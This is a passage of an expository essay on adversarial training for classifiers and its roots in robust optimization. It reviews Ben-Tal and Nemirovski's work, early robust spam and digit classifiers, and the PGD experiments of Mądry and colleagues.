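$$a\cdot w - \varepsilon\|w\|_1 \ge b \;\;\text{(box)}, \qquad a\cdot w - \varepsilon\|w\|_2 \ge b \;\;\text{(ball)}.$$

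Both are cases of one rule. Every norm has a dual norm, which measures how much a change of size 1 can achieve against given weights:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1}\; \delta\cdot w.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ norms are dual to each other, and $\ell_2$ is its own dual. For any norm ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the robust counterpart subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm.

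In the running example, the input $(1, 0.5)$ takes the place of the uncertain coefficients and the weights $(2,-1)$ are the decision. The original score is 1.5, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

| Uncertainty set | Dual norm of the weights | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Box ($\ell_\infty$) | 3 | $1.5 - 0.2\times 3 = 0.9$ |
| Euclidean ball ($\ell_2$) | $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ | about 1.05 |
| Total change at most 0.2 ($\ell_1$) | 2 | $1.5 - 0.2\times 2 = 1.1$ |

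The worst point in the Euclidean ball is about $(0.82, 0.59)$. In the last row, the attacker does best by using the whole budget on the first coordinate, which has the larger weight.

The box around a 784-pixel image has $2^{784}$ corners, or about $10^{236}$, which is far too many to check individually. The robust counterpart avoids this by introducing a variable $u_j$ for each weight, with $-u_j \le w_j \le u_j$, and replacing $\|w\|_1$ with the sum of the $u_j$. This gives 1,569 linear inequalities, so a linear program with box uncertainty remains a linear program. With ball uncertainty, it becomes a conic quadratic program, which interior-point methods also solve efficiently.

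### Ninety linear programs

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested how fragile ordinary optimal solutions are. They used 90 problems from NETLIB, a standard collection for testing optimization software that includes problems from real applications.

The largest failures came from PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint requires a sum to be at least 23.4. Some of its coefficients, such as 8.598819, look like measurements or forecasts that nobody could know so exactly. At the optimal solution, one term with a coefficient of exactly 1 contributes about 104,958 and seven uncertain terms subtract about 104,935, so the sum just meets the requirement.

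If every uncertain coefficient can be wrong by 0.1%, the sum can fall by $0.001 \times 104{,}935$, or about 105, when all the errors lower it. This is the box formula with a separate interval for each coefficient, and the shortfall is about 450% of the required 23.4. (*Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) attributes the 450% to errors of 0.01%, but the arithmetic fits only 0.1%.) When errors of up to 0.1% were drawn at random 1,000 times, the constraint failed in about half the draws, and the shortfall exceeded 150% of the requirement in 18% of the draws.

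In the full study, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski treated a coefficient as exact if it appeared in an equation or equaled a fraction with a denominator of at most 100. They treated all other coefficients as uncertain. They solved each problem with standard software, changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%, and checked whether the solution still satisfied the constraints.

In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. In six of these the violation exceeded 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski computed robust solutions to the fragile problems, using both box and ellipsoidal uncertainty sets. Protection against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%.

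The rule for spotting uncertain coefficients is a guess based on how the numbers look. The study therefore shows how fragile an optimal solution can be, but not how often real plans have failed for this reason.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had already suggested in 1998 why protection sacrificed so little performance: practical problems often have many nearly optimal solutions, and ordinary optimization tends to return one at the edge of that set, where a small change in the data can ruin it. Their example was a cantilever, a frame of thin bars fixed at one end, which they optimized for a single load. A force one tenth as strong in the wrong place produced more than 3,000 times the compliance, a measure of how far a structure gives way. A robust design was only 0.24% worse under the intended load, and its compliance under any small stray load was at most 1.003 times the original optimum.

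### Measurement errors and attackers

Adversarial examples against linear classifiers and the failure of PILOT4 both arise when small changes add up because they all push in the same direction. In both cases, the original optimization treated its data as exact, so it did not reward solutions for staying away from the point of failure.

Random errors, however, are enough to violate the PILOT4 constraint, whereas random noise is much less effective than an attack against an image classifier. The number of terms explains much of this difference. A few large terms dominate the PILOT4 constraint, and the worst case is only about three times the standard deviation of the random error. For a linear classifier with 784 equal-sized weights, the worst case is 28 times the standard deviation when each pixel moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random.

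This is also why robust optimization moved away from Soyster's intervals. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski consider boxes too conservative for random errors, which are very unlikely to all take their most dangerous values at once. If the errors are independent, average zero and never exceed $\varepsilon$, then

$$\Pr\big[\,\delta\cdot w < -\Omega\,\varepsilon\,\|w\|_2\,\big] \le e^{-\Omega^2/2}.$$

With $\Omega = 5.26$, the right side is about one in a million, so a ball of radius $5.26\,\varepsilon$ gives nearly complete protection. For 784 equal weights, the worst-case damage over this ball is less than a fifth of the worst-case damage over the box.

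One antenna design problem used 40 rings and aimed to keep sensitivity low in unwanted directions. The design that ignored errors had a predicted level of 0.018, but manufacturing errors of 0.1% raised it to at least 97 across a sample of 100. Designs that protected against an ellipsoid of errors and a box of errors achieved 0.065 and 0.110, respectively. Bertsimas and Sim later referred to the performance given up for such protection in the title of their paper, *The Price of Robustness*.

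The argument for the ball fails against an attacker, who can choose the combination of errors that chance almost never produces. Returning to the box, the most conservative of these models, was therefore the right choice for adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ limit.

The consequences of failure also differ. In a chemical plant, a plan that uses more of a material at one stage than the previous stage produced can halt the process. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore treat such constraints as hard, allowing no violation. In adversarial training, the requirement is to predict the correct label, which researchers assume stays the same throughout the perturbation set. This assumption about how people would label the image is plausible when the changes are too small to see. Training also tolerates violations because it minimizes an average loss, so the network can fail on some examples if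 it does well enough on others.

### Networks and safe approximations

The first step in deriving the robust counterpart used linearity to split the score into the original score and a separate effect of the change. In a deep network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the other pixels, so the score does not split this way and there is no fixed set of pixel weights from which to compute a dual norm.

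A very small network is enough to cause trouble. Consider

$$f(x) = |2x_1 - x_2| + |2x_2 - x_1| + |x_1 + x_2|,$$

where both inputs can vary between $-1$ and 1. This is a network with one hidden layer of six rectified linear units, the standard components that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. It takes two of them to compute each absolute value, because $|z| = \max(0,z)+\max(0,-z)$.

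The function is convex, so its maximum over the square is at a corner. $f$ equals 4 at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and 6 at the other two corners. A gradient search that starts at $(0.1, 0.1)$ climbs to $(1,1)$ and stops there, short of the maximum, because every small move back into the square lowers $f$.

With two inputs, one can check all four corners, but checking every corner becomes impractical with many inputs. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that maximizing such sums of absolute values over a box is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Even getting within 4% of the maximum is NP-hard. The function in their example of an uncertain constraint is also a network with one hidden layer, so the result applies to networks too.

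When the exact worst case is too hard to compute, robust optimization uses a safe approximation, a tractable problem in which every acceptable decision is also acceptable in the true worst-case problem. The usual way to build one is to replace the worst case with an upper bound. In the small network, the three absolute values can be at most 3, 3 and 2, so $f$ cannot exceed 8. This bound proves that $f$ stays below 10, but it cannot prove that $f$ stays below 7, even though the network meets that limit too.

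The gradient search makes the opposite error and underestimates the maximum. With a limit of 5, it would find no violation, although $f$ reaches 6. Adversarial training on deep networks relies on such searches, so it gives no guarantee. Certified training avoids this problem by using an upper bound.

A bound is useful only if it is not too cautious. In 2002, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski proposed a way to measure how cautious an approximation is. Its level of conservativeness is at most $\alpha$ if every decision it rejects would actually fail once the uncertainty set grew by a factor of $\alpha$. For convex quadratic constraints with box uncertainty, they report an approximation whose level is at most $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. They consider such a factor acceptable because people usually know the size of their errors only roughly.

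### Adversarial training as a robust optimization problem

The objection that adversarial training has an uncertain average instead of hard constraints turns out to be weak. Ben-Tal and colleagues show how to move uncertainty from the objective of a linear program into its constraints by adding a variable, and the same step works here. With a variable $t_i$ for each of $n$ training examples, adversarial training becomes

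$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)\le t_i \;\text{ for every } \delta\in S \text{ and every } i.$$

At the optimum, each $t_i$ equals the worst-case loss on its example, because a larger value would only raise the average. The constraints are now hard, and the objective contains no uncertain data. The network may still do badly on an example, but this makes $t_i$ large, which raises the objective.

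The problem also satisfies the other assumptions in the basic version of Ben-Tal and colleagues' theory. The decision maker commits before the data are known, as the parameters are fixed before the attacker acts. The decision maker is responsible only for data inside the uncertainty set, and the guarantee from a small worst-case loss likewise covers only perturbations inside the perturbation set. Robust optimization also takes the worst case of each constraint separately, which corresponds to solving the inner maximization separately for each example.

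This definition does not require the loss to be convex. Ben-Tal and colleagues write that the methodology applies to any optimization problem whose numerical data can be separated from its structure. In adversarial training, the images are the data, and the network's architecture and loss function are the structure. Convexity matters for whether the problem can be solved, and adversarial training does not meet the standard for solvability that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski set in 1998, because PGD provides neither the exact worst case nor an upper bound on it. But they and their colleagues also studied many NP-hard worst-case problems, and did not regard them as outside robust optimization.

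Anderson and colleagues accordingly present robust training as drawing on robust optimization, and cite Soyster as well as El Ghaoui and Lebret among its sources. On the strictest reading of the definitions, the min-max problem of 2017 is itself a robust optimization problem, because it is ordinary training with an uncertainty set around each input. This is true whether or not the people who formulated it had read any of this work.

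## The case for forgotten predecessors among robust classifiers

The case for forgotten predecessors draws on two lines of work from 2002 to 2012. In one, several groups trained classifiers against a worst case, most of them using the convex programs and duality arguments of robust optimization. In the other, computer security researchers studied how attackers fool classifiers.

### Spam filters and the start date

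Biggio and Roli trace adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defenses against them, to a 2004 paper on spam filters by Dalvi and colleagues. They reject the later start date of 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented adversarial examples for deep networks. Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek in 2005, showed that a spammer could fool a linear filter by changing a few words while keeping the message readable. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks into those that corrupt the training data and those that alter the inputs to a trained model. The field had a workshop at a major machine learning conference in 2007, and its own security workshop reached its tenth edition in 2017.

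Biggio gave an example of such an attack in the 2025 keynote. A linear filter gives the word "start" a weight of 2, "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" a weight of 1 each, and "campus" a weight of −4. An email with the first five words scores 6, and the filter blocks anything above 0. Writing "St4rt" and "b4ng" hides two words from the filter and lowers the score to 3. Adding "campus" lowers it to −1, and the email gets through. Such attacks exploit the largest weights, so before 2010 several groups proposed filters with more even weights, which would force a spammer to change more words.

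Biggio and Roli describe the defense of Dalvi and colleagues as repeated retraining on simulated attacks, and find it not very different from adversarial training of deep networks. They consider both methods heuristic because neither has formal guarantees of convergence or robustness. They present robust optimization, which they define as the min-max problem of 2017, as a more efficient approach. Their examples are two papers on support vector machines, from 2009 and 2013, and the papers by Goodfellow and colleagues and by Mądry and colleagues.

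Biggio and Roli's timeline supports the account less well than the older papers themselves do. In it, they credit Szegedy and colleagues with an early implementation of adversarial training, and Goodfellow and colleagues with its min-max formulation. The older side of the timeline contains no min-max training. Globerson and Roweis (2006) derived a min-max defense in *Nightmare at Test Time*, but the timeline lists their paper only as work on evading spam filters. Biggio showed the same timeline again in 2025, adding that progress was still small after more than 20 years because reliable evaluation is difficult.

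### Deleting the most useful features

Globerson and Roweis wanted classifiers that would keep working when some input features disappeared after training. A camera may lose pixels, for example, or spammers may stop using a telltale word. Since nobody can know which features will disappear, Globerson and Roweis assumed an opponent who sets $K$ features of each example to zero, choosing those whose removal does the most harm.

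They used a linear classifier with the hinge loss of support vector machines, $[1 - y\,w\cdot x]_+$, where the subscript means that negative values count as zero. The loss is therefore zero when $y\,w\cdot x \ge 1$. Feature $j$ contributes $c_j = y\,w_j x_j$ towards the correct answer, so the worst deletion removes the $K$ features with the largest contributions.

In the running example, with weights $(2,-1)$, input $(1, 0.5)$ and label $+1$, the features contribute 2 and $-0.5$ to the score. An opponent who may delete one feature deletes the first, which lowers the score from 1.5 to $-0.5$ and raises the hinge loss from 0 to 1.5. Deleting the second feature would help the classifier by raising the score to 2.

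When the model is fixed, the inner maximization therefore only requires sorting the contributions. Training is harder because their order changes with the weights. Globerson and Roweis removed the maximization in four steps.

1. Write the damage to one example as $s = \max_\alpha \sum_j \alpha_j c_j$, where each $\alpha_j$ is 1 for a deleted feature and 0 otherwise, and the $\alpha_j$ add up to $K$.
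2. Allow each $\alpha_j$ to take any value between 0 and 1. The maximum stays the same, because a linear function has a maximum at some corner of the allowed region, and at every corner each $\alpha_j$ is 0 or 1.
3. Replace the maximization with its dual, a minimization with the same value:

$$s = \min_{z,\,v}\; Kz + \sum_j v_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad v_j \ge 0,\;\; z + v_j \ge c_j .$$

4. Minimize over the weights, $z$ and $v$ together.

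The third step works because any allowed $z$ and $v$ give an upper bound on the damage:

$$\sum_j \alpha_j c_j \;\le\; \sum_j \alpha_j (z+v_j) \;\le\; Kz + \sum_j v_j .$$

Linear programming duality guarantees that the smallest such bound is exact. In the example, $z=2$ and $v=(0,0)$ satisfy the constraints and give a bound of 2, which is exactly how far the score fell. The complete training problem for $n$ examples is

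$$\min_{w,z,v}\; \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[1 - y_i\,w\cdot x_i + Kz_i + \sum_j v_{ij}\Big]_+ \quad\text{subject to}\quad v_{ij}\ge 0,\;\; z_i+v_{ij}\ge y_i w_j x_{ij}.$$

The first term discourages large weights, and the constant $C$ sets the balance between the two terms. This is a convex quadratic program, and it is a robust counterpart in the sense of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, with deletions as the uncertainty set. (Globerson and Roweis describe $K$ as a maximum, but their formula deletes exactly $K$ features. The difference matters only when the opponent would have to delete features that count against the correct label.)

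The program needs a variable for every feature of every training example, and Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible for about a thousand of each. Their experiments were smaller. They chose 12 pairs of MNIST digits that an ordinary support vector machine found difficult, trained on 50 images per digit, and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from each test image. As more pixels were deleted, the robust classifier's error grew more slowly than the ordinary one's. On a public spam dataset, with 50 training emails, the robust classifier did better even when no words were deleted. Globerson and Roweis suggest that the ordinary classifier had overfitted or that the emails had changed over time. On a second collection, from one author's mailbox, the advantage disappeared after about 20 deletions, when both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class.

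However, they deleted the test features at random, so these results do not measure robust accuracy. Random deletion is much milder than the worst case, which is also why the best $K$ could be smaller than the number of deleted features. The best $K$ for telling 4s from 7s with 50 missing pixels was 25. The computed worst cases were also easy to see, unlike the adversarial examples that later surprised deep learning researchers. For example, deleting the worst 50 pixels made a handwritten 5 look like a 3.

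Globerson and Roweis also tried a different opponent, who must delete the same features from every example. The training problem is still convex, but they found no efficient way to compute the worst deletion unless there are few enough combinations to try them all. Adversarial training avoids this difficulty because it also searches for the worst change to each example separately.

### Training loops from 2007 and 2008

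In *Convex Learning with Invariances*, Teo, Globerson and colleagues extended the method from deletions to any set of transformations that should leave the label unchanged, such as shifting a digit by a pixel or writing "V1agra" for "Viagra". They minimized the loss under the worst transformation of each example. The set can take any mathematical form, as long as the user can supply a procedure for finding the worst transformation in it.

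They proved that this worst-case loss is convex in the classifier's weights. For any one transformation and wrong answer, the loss is linear in the weights, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. The classifier may still be nonlinear in its input. With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, for example, it scores an input by a weighted sum of the input's similarities to training examples, and those similarities are nonlinear in the input.

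One of the two algorithms in the paper repeatedly picks a training example, finds the transformation that is worst for the current classifier, and takes a gradient step on the transformed example. Apart from an extra step that stops the weights from growing too large, this is the adversarial training loop with a batch of one. As in the deep learning version, the algorithm holds the worst transformation constant when computing the gradient. Teo and colleagues proved that the algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best classifier as the number of steps grows.

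They used other solvers for their experiments, so the paper describes the loop but does not test it. On MNIST they allowed 20 transformations, including small shifts, rotations and changes of scale, and trained on 10 to 50 images per digit. Training on the worst transformation was clearly more accurate than ordinary training. So was training on all 20 transformed copies, but the resulting classifier had to store about twice as many examples.

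Their spam experiment was much larger, with 4,000 training emails and 206,908 word features. The opponent could rescale the counts of a few words within set limits, and sorting the contributions was again enough to find the worst choice. Accuracy was 74.75% with the ordinary hinge loss, 81.73% with protection against deletions and 83.71% with protection against rescaling. Nobody had altered the test emails to fool these filters, so the gain shows that worst-case training helped with mail that differed from the training set, but it is little evidence of how the filters would perform against an attacker who knows them.

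Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, did test against such an attacker. They gave every feature a value and let the opponent delete any set of features whose total value stayed within a limit. The exact training problem is a linear program with one constraint for every possible deletion, far too many to handle directly. They again used duality to reduce it to a manageable size. The smaller program is exact when every feature has a value of 0 or 1, and its error is bounded otherwise.

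Dekel and Shamir also adapted the Perceptron, a learning algorithm from 1958 that corrects its weights one example at a time. In their version, the opponent first deletes the features whose removal hurts the current classifier most, and the algorithm then updates only the weights of the remaining features. In the running example, the opponent deletes the first feature, which turns the score negative. With a step size of 1, the update changes the second weight from $-1$ to $-0.5$ and leaves the first at 2. This method also trains on the worst case for the current model, and Dekel and Shamir proved a limit on the resulting loss.

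In one set of tests, a greedy opponent removed the most valuable features from each test email or digit, and both methods made fewer errors than an ordinary support vector machine. An experiment on artificial data shows why. Dekel and Shamir flipped 20% of the labels at random, then added two features that copied the label. The ordinary classifier relied almost entirely on the copies, and its error rose to 47.7% when both were missing. The robust classifier's error was 22%, close to the best possible, because a cap on its largest weight forced it to spread weight over many features.

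### Distributions, intervals and boxes

Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002), in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, took the worst case over whole distributions, as Wald had. They assumed only the mean and covariance of each class were known, and minimized the largest probability of error that any distributions with those means and covariances could produce.

If a linear classifier places the average score of a class $k$ standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary, the worst-case probability of error for that class is $1/(1+k^2)$, by the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. At three standard deviations this is 10%, compared with about 0.13% for a normal distribution. Training is a second-order cone program, about as hard to solve as a support vector machine, and kernels extend the method to curved boundaries. Training also gives an upper bound on the error for future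 data, but the bound is only as good as the estimates of the means and covariances.

This problem resembles Wald's theory more than adversarial training, because the opponent has no particular input to alter. A 2003 technical report by El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis is much closer to adversarial training. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012), in *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, describe it as minimizing the worst-case loss over data in given intervals. If every interval extends $\varepsilon$ on either side of the recorded value, the intervals form the $\ell_\infty$ box of the 2017 problem. The forgotten-predecessors and continuity accounts overlap here, since El Ghaoui was one of the founders of modern robust optimization and was already lecturing on *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems* (2002).

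Zhou and colleagues also used boxes, but allowed the opponent to change only malicious examples. In their "free-range" attack, the opponent can move every feature a fixed fraction of the way towards its highest or lowest possible value. Suppose that both features in the running example range from 0 to 2, the label $+1$ means "malicious", and the fraction is 0.2. The opponent can then lower the first feature from 1 to 0.8 and raise the second from 0.5 to 0.8, which reduces the score from 1.5 to 0.8.

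Their "restrained" attack limits how much a spammer can disguise an email, because an email that looked completely innocent would no longer sell anything. Each feature can move only towards a typical legitimate value, and the further away that value is, the smaller the share of the distance the feature may cover. As in the 2006 paper, duality turned both versions into convex quadratic programs.

Zhou and colleagues tested both versions against a third attack, which moved malicious points towards randomly chosen legitimate ones, to avoid favoring either version. Classifiers trained against the most severe attacks did badly when the actual attacks were mild. Training against the restrained attack gave better overall results across a wide range of attack strengths.

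### Games in which the attacker has other interests

The min-max formula assumes a zero-sum game. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues studied a game in which the two sides' interests are not strictly opposed. Zhou and colleagues describe it as a game between a naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent given the label, and an opponent who also has costs to consider, with each side knowing the other's parameters. Brückner and Scheffer later used Stackelberg games, in which one player commits first and the other responds in its own interest.

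In the keynote's spam filter example, adding both "campus" and "university" to the email lowers its score from 6 to $-1$. Suppose that getting through is worth 5 to the spammer and each change costs 3. The attack then costs more than it is worth, so a rational spammer leaves the email alone and the filter blocks it. Min-max training against any two changes would still count this email as a failure, and might sacrifice accuracy on other emails to prevent the attack.

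These games are therefore less closely related to adversarial training, even if the retraining that Biggio and Roli attribute to Dalvi and colleagues looks similar. The games can describe attackers more realistically, but only if the designer knows what the attackers want, and Biggio and Roli doubt that real attackers have the objectives the games assign them. A worst-case formulation needs only a limit on what the attacker can change.

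### The gradient attack of 2013

In early 2013, Šrndić and Laskov published a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. Their attack worked half the time against a linear classifier, but only 0.025% of the time against a support vector machine with an RBF kernel. They suspected that the nonlinear classifier was robust because its transformation of the features was hard to invert.

Biggio and colleagues, with Šrndić and Laskov among them, showed later that year that no inversion was necessary. If $g(x)$ is the classifier's score for "malicious", its gradient already tells the attacker how to change each feature. They formulated the attack as

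$$\min_{\delta}\; g(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\;\; x+\delta\in[0,1]^d,$$

and solved it approximately by projected gradient descent. For an RBF support vector machine, each step pulls the input towards nearby legitimate training examples and pushes it away from malicious ones. For a neural network, the chain rule supplies the gradient.

Biggio lists two main experiments. In the first, a few changes to the pixels of a handwritten 3 made a nonlinear classifier label it as a 7. The second used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, and the attacker could only add keywords, to avoid breaking the malicious code. Biggio and colleagues also trained a substitute on 100 files of their own and transferred the attacks to classifiers they could not inspect. In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov used the method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

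For a malicious example, lowering $g$ raises the loss, so this attack is an inner maximization. It is closer to the 2017 inner maximization than the 2014 attack by Szegedy and colleagues is, since theirs looked for the smallest change that would cause a mistake. Biggio and Roli argue that a real attacker would use the whole budget to make the classifier as confidently wrong as possible, and that security tests should do the same. But Biggio and colleagues did not train on the examples they had made, and all the main contributions that Biggio and Roli list for the paper concern attacks.

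### How close the predecessors came

| Work | What the opponent may choose | Model | Method for the worst case | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanckriet and colleagues, 2002 | Any distributions with the given means and covariances | Linear, or nonlinear with a kernel | Formula, then a second-order cone program | Comparisons with other methods, including support vector machines |
| Globerson and Roweis, 2006 | $K$ features to delete from each example | Linear support vector machine | Sorting; duality for training | 50 training images per digit; 50 training emails |
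| Teo and colleagues, 2007 | One transformation of each example | Support vector machines, including an RBF kernel | Direct search or sorting | 10 to 50 training images per digit; 4,000 training emails |
| Dekel and Shamir, 2008 | Features to delete, up to a total value | Linear classifier | Duality, or the worst deletion at each Perceptron update | Spam and 4s versus 7s, with random and greedy deletion |
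| Zhou and colleagues, 2012 | Changes to malicious examples, within a box or towards legitimate data | Linear support vector machine | Duality | Two artificial datasets, 100 runs each; real data |

These papers show that the min-max training objective was not new in 2017, or even in 2014. By 2008 researchers had also published the method of alternating attacks with model updates, and had proved that it works. This work is more forgotten than Biggio and Roli's timeline suggests, because the timeline also omits most of it. Yet the papers from 2006 to 2008 appeared at the leading machine learning conferences. Sensor failures and small training sets motivated them at least as much as attackers did.

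All five methods trained models whose loss is convex in the weights, and in nearly every case a formula, a sort or a linear program gave the exact worst case. The proofs depend on both properties. Even the kernel classifier of Teo and colleagues, which is nonlinear in its input, had only 20 transformations to check. A deep network whose input images can each vary within a box has neither property, so the older training methods could not simply be applied to it. The 2013 attack worked on neural networks without needing an exact worst case, but it was a way to break a classifier that had already been trained. Using it in the older training loop would have meant giving up the guarantees that justified the loop.

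## The case that the deep learning version was new

Mądry and colleagues claimed that the old training loop also works well enough for deep networks, which the earlier proofs do not cover. Two earlier groups had formulated the same problem for neural networks, but they thought the inner maximization might be too hard and replaced the loss with a linear approximation. According to Mądry and colleagues, another team had trained networks on multi-step attacks, but the networks did not become resistant to them.

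Their case rests on experiments with two small image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The experiments test how well gradient search solves the inner problem, how large a network has to be, and whether the resulting robustness extends to attacks not used in training.

### A hundred thousand restarts

To find out how much a local search misses, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each collection. They started PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each image and ran it until the loss stopped rising, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

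The searches ended about as far apart as random points in the box, and the changes they made to the input were nearly at right angles to one another. The loss dipped along the line between two endpoints but stayed well above its value at a random point. Yet the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. Which local maximum a search gets stuck at therefore seems to make little difference to the loss it reaches.

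This is not true of every network. In the two-input network $f$ from the discussion of robust optimization, gradient search reaches the true maximum of 6 from three quarters of the starting square but stops at 4 from the other quarter, so a histogram of the final values would have two peaks. Even so, the chance that ten random restarts would all miss the maximum is only about one in a million.

Restarts can find a maximum only if enough starting points lead to it. If a much higher loss existed, 100,000 restarts would almost certainly find it if one start in 10,000 led there, but would almost certainly miss it if only one in a billion did. The box around an MNIST image has 784 dimensions, so it could contain a region that small. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated higher maxima may exist, but argue that an attacker using gradients would also have trouble finding them. This is a reasonable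 argument about attackers, but it does not establish the value of the maximum.

Madry et al. had less support for their approach to the outer minimization. Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to their networks, so they relied on the training curves, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily.

### One step and many steps

The best evidence that the method mattered comes from CIFAR-10, where Mądry and colleagues trained the same networks in three ways. The attacker could change each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, by up to 8. PGD took seven steps of size 2 during training and 20 such steps in the hardest test. The "wide" network is the "simple" one with layers ten times as wide.

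| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | Simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | Simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

FGSM training and PGD training both try to solve the same min-max problem and differ only in how thoroughly they search for the worst change to the input. Switching from FGSM to PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 45.8%.

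The FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, which should not happen if the attack does any damage. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its one step, and the resulting pattern can reveal the label. A network that learns to recognize the pattern scores well against FGSM but has no defense against other attacks. Anyone who tested these networks only with FGSM would have concluded that they were far more robust than the PGD-trained ones.

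On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker could change each by up to 0.3, the results were much better. FGSM reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. After PGD training, the same kind of network had an accuracy of 98.8% on clean images and 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD. Accuracy fell to 91.8% with 100 steps and to 89.3% when 20 restarts were added, the worst result that Mądry and colleagues reported. The extra search fooled the network on almost 4% more of the test images, even though the losses at different local maxima are similar, because a small difference in loss can change the predicted label of an image close to the network's decision boundary.

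Mądry and colleagues also tried attacks that the training had not used. One maximizes the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct score instead of the usual loss. Under this attack, accuracy was 94.0% on MNIST and 46.8% on CIFAR-10. Another used PGD examples made on a separately trained copy of the network, as an attacker without access to the original might. Accuracy was then 95.7% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10. These results are encouraging, but both attacks use gradients and stay inside the same box of allowed perturbations, so they are not very different from the attack used in training.

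### Why robust networks have to be larger

A network needs a more complicated boundary to separate boxes than to separate points. Suppose that two positive examples lie at $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$, and a negative one lies at $(1,-0.5)$. A horizontal line at height $-0.25$ separates them. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.3, the classifier has to separate the boxes around the examples, and no straight line can do that. The point $(1,-0.25)$ is in the negative example's box, and it is halfway between $(0,-0.25)$ and $(2,-0.25)$, which are in the positive examples' boxes. A linear score at the halfway point is the average of the scores at the two ends, so it cannot be negative if both of those are positive. The three boxes do not overlap, so a bent boundary can still separate them.

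To test this on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same digit for every image. Larger networks did not do this, and their worst-case training loss fell as their size increased.

On CIFAR-10, the wide network's average loss on attacked training images was 0.0218, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct label. The simple network's loss was 1.11. The wide network had therefore nearly solved the min-max problem on its training images, at least as measured with PGD, but it still misclassified more than half of the test images under 20-step PGD. Its robust accuracy was only about two percentage points higher than the simple network's.

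Most of the remaining difficulty was thus in generalizing to new images, which is a statistical problem rather than an optimization problem. Later work called part of this problem robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning (2025)* illustrates it with an 18-layer network trained against 10-step PGD. Robust accuracy on test images jumps when the learning rate first drops, at epoch 100, and then declines as training continues.

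### The first-order adversary

A first-order attack uses only the loss and its gradient with respect to the input. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no such attack would find much higher losses than PGD, so that a network trained to resist PGD would resist them all. They compared this to cryptography, which protects messages only against opponents with a realistic amount of computing power. They considered the limit to first-order attacks natural because nearly all large-scale optimization in machine learning uses gradients.

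The conjecture does not cover changes outside the perturbation set or attacks that work without gradients. Mądry and colleagues also made their wording more cautious. Their first version, from June 2017, listed the use of an "optimal" first-order adversary among its contributions, and they changed "optimal" to "reliable" in the final version of 2019.

In the final version, Mądry and colleagues also admit that PGD probably overstated the MNIST network's robustness to changes of limited Euclidean length. They had trained the network only for the $\ell_\infty$ box, yet PGD could not find adversarial examples even at a Euclidean length of 4.5, which is enough to turn 20 pixels from black to white. Changes of that size can make a digit look like a different one. An attack that uses only the predicted labels, not gradients, showed that the network was much more fragile.

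The network's first layer shows the likely reason. Only three of its 32 filters were active, and each had a single nonzero weight, so all they did was compare pixels with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. A pixel with a value of 0.1 gives an output of zero, and still does if the attacker raises it by the full 0.3. This works very well as a defense against changes inside the box. But it also causes what researchers call gradient masking: the gradient for that pixel is zero, so PGD's steps don't change it, even when the attacker is allowed a larger change that would cross the threshold.

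Schott and colleagues (2018) found in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* that the network was highly susceptible to changes limited by Euclidean length or by the number of altered pixels, and that it classified unrecognizable images with high certainty. These findings don't contradict the guarantee for the box, but they show that PGD can fail to find an adversarial example even when one exists.

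### How the numbers held up

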